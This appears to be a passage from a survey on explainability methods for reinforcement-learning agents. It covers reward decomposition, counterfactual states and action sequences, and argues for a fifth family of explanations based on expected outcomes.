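Reward decomposition stays closer to the agent's own calculation. Before training, the designer splits the reward into named types c, so that R(s, a) = Σ R_c(s, a). The agent learns a separate action value for each type, and these add up to the usual one:

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

Suppose a spacecraft earns reward for landing well and loses reward for burning fuel, and has to choose between actions A and B.

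| | Landing | Fuel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 10 | −2 | 8 |
| Action B | 6 | −1 | 5 |
| A minus B | +4 | −1 | +3 |

The agent chooses A. The last row is a **reward difference explanation**. It shows that A burns more fuel than the alternative, but that its advantage in landing is larger than this disadvantage. A **minimal sufficient explanation** shortens this by keeping the fewest advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages. Here the landing advantage is enough on its own, because 4 is greater than 1. If A also had an advantage of 0.5 for staying upright, the shorter explanation would leave it out.

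The differences matter more than the values. If landing were worth 10 under both actions, it would still be the largest part of A's value but no reason to prefer A to B.

The parts add up to the correct total only if they all assume the same policy. For example, an agent might have time to reach only one of two rewards, 10 on the left or 10 on the right. If each part learned the best return for its own reward, the parts would add up to 20, which no policy can earn.

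According to Saulières, a user study by Anderson and colleagues (2020) compared reward decomposition with object saliency maps. People understood the agent better when the explanation included reward decomposition, though these explanations may have overloaded some of them. The main limitation of reward decomposition is that someone has to choose the reward types in advance. It also doesn't explain why the network values the landing at 10. Milani and colleagues suggest combining it with influence methods to find which experiences shaped each part.

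Towers and colleagues (2024) split the value by time instead, training the agent to predict each of its next n rewards. This could suit Breakout, where all the reward comes from breaking bricks but a move may not bring a reward until seconds later.

### Changing the state or the actions

For an agent, a counterfactual input is a nearby state in which it would have acted differently. Olson and colleagues (2021) generate such states for Atari games in three steps:

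1. An encoder compresses the frame, while a second network tries to recover the agent's action from the result. The encoder learns to leave out the information that would let it succeed.
2. A generator learns to rebuild the frame from the compressed version and the agent's action probabilities.
3. Giving the generator different probabilities produces a similar frame that should go with a different action.

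The counterfactual this method produces may be useless. For one Ms. Pac-Man frame in which the agent moved right, the "move left" version had no Ms. Pac-Man in it. A later method, by Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), put her in a safe part of the maze on the left. Gajcin and Dusparic (2024) add the stricter condition that the agent could reach the counterfactual state through its own actions.

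A counterfactual sequence shows what would happen if the agent acted differently. Van der Waa and colleagues (2018) let a user propose an alternative. Their method adjusts the agent's action values so that it follows the proposal for a while, then compares the likely results. Tsirtsis and colleagues (2021) look for a sequence that leads to a better outcome while changing at most k of the agent's actions. An algorithm can find one efficiently when the number of states is finite, but the problem is NP-hard when states are continuous, so an efficient general method probably doesn't exist.

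A counterfactual that changes the state shows what the agent's choice depends on, whereas one that changes the sequence shows what the choice led to. The second kind could show that an action was a mistake without revealing why the agent chose it.

### Is there a fifth family?

Expected outcomes arguably belong in a fifth family because they explain a decision by what comes after it, while the other four families explain it by what came before it or produced it. This distinction was unnecessary in a grouping designed for classifiers. The evidence also differs. If an agent is playing a ball game, we can test a heat map by covering the ball and a forecast by letting the game continue. People also ordinarily explain actions by goals and expectations, both of which appear in Dazeley and colleagues' framework.

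The argument against grouping these methods together is that they have little in common. Counterfactual states are closest to feature attribution. Reward decomposition is partly interpretable by design, since it splits the agent's values into readable parts. As for expected outcomes, a present choice can be caused by the agent's prediction of a future event but not by the event itself, and concept methods already look for predictions inside networks. The arrows that Bush and colleagues decoded from their Sokoban agent are an example of such predictions.

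We would accept a fifth family for agents, limited to predictions that the agent uses to choose its actions. Reward decomposition would then belong to two families, because the sum of its parts determines the action. The lines of play in AlphaZero's search would also qualify. Forecasts from a separate simulator would not, even if accurate, and neither would most counterfactual sequences.

An experimenter could test this condition in the spacecraft example by lowering the landing value of A from 10 to 6. The total for A would fall to 4, and the agent should switch to B. The prediction can pass this test even if it is wrong. If A in fact leads to a crash, the expected landing was still the agent's reason for choosing it.
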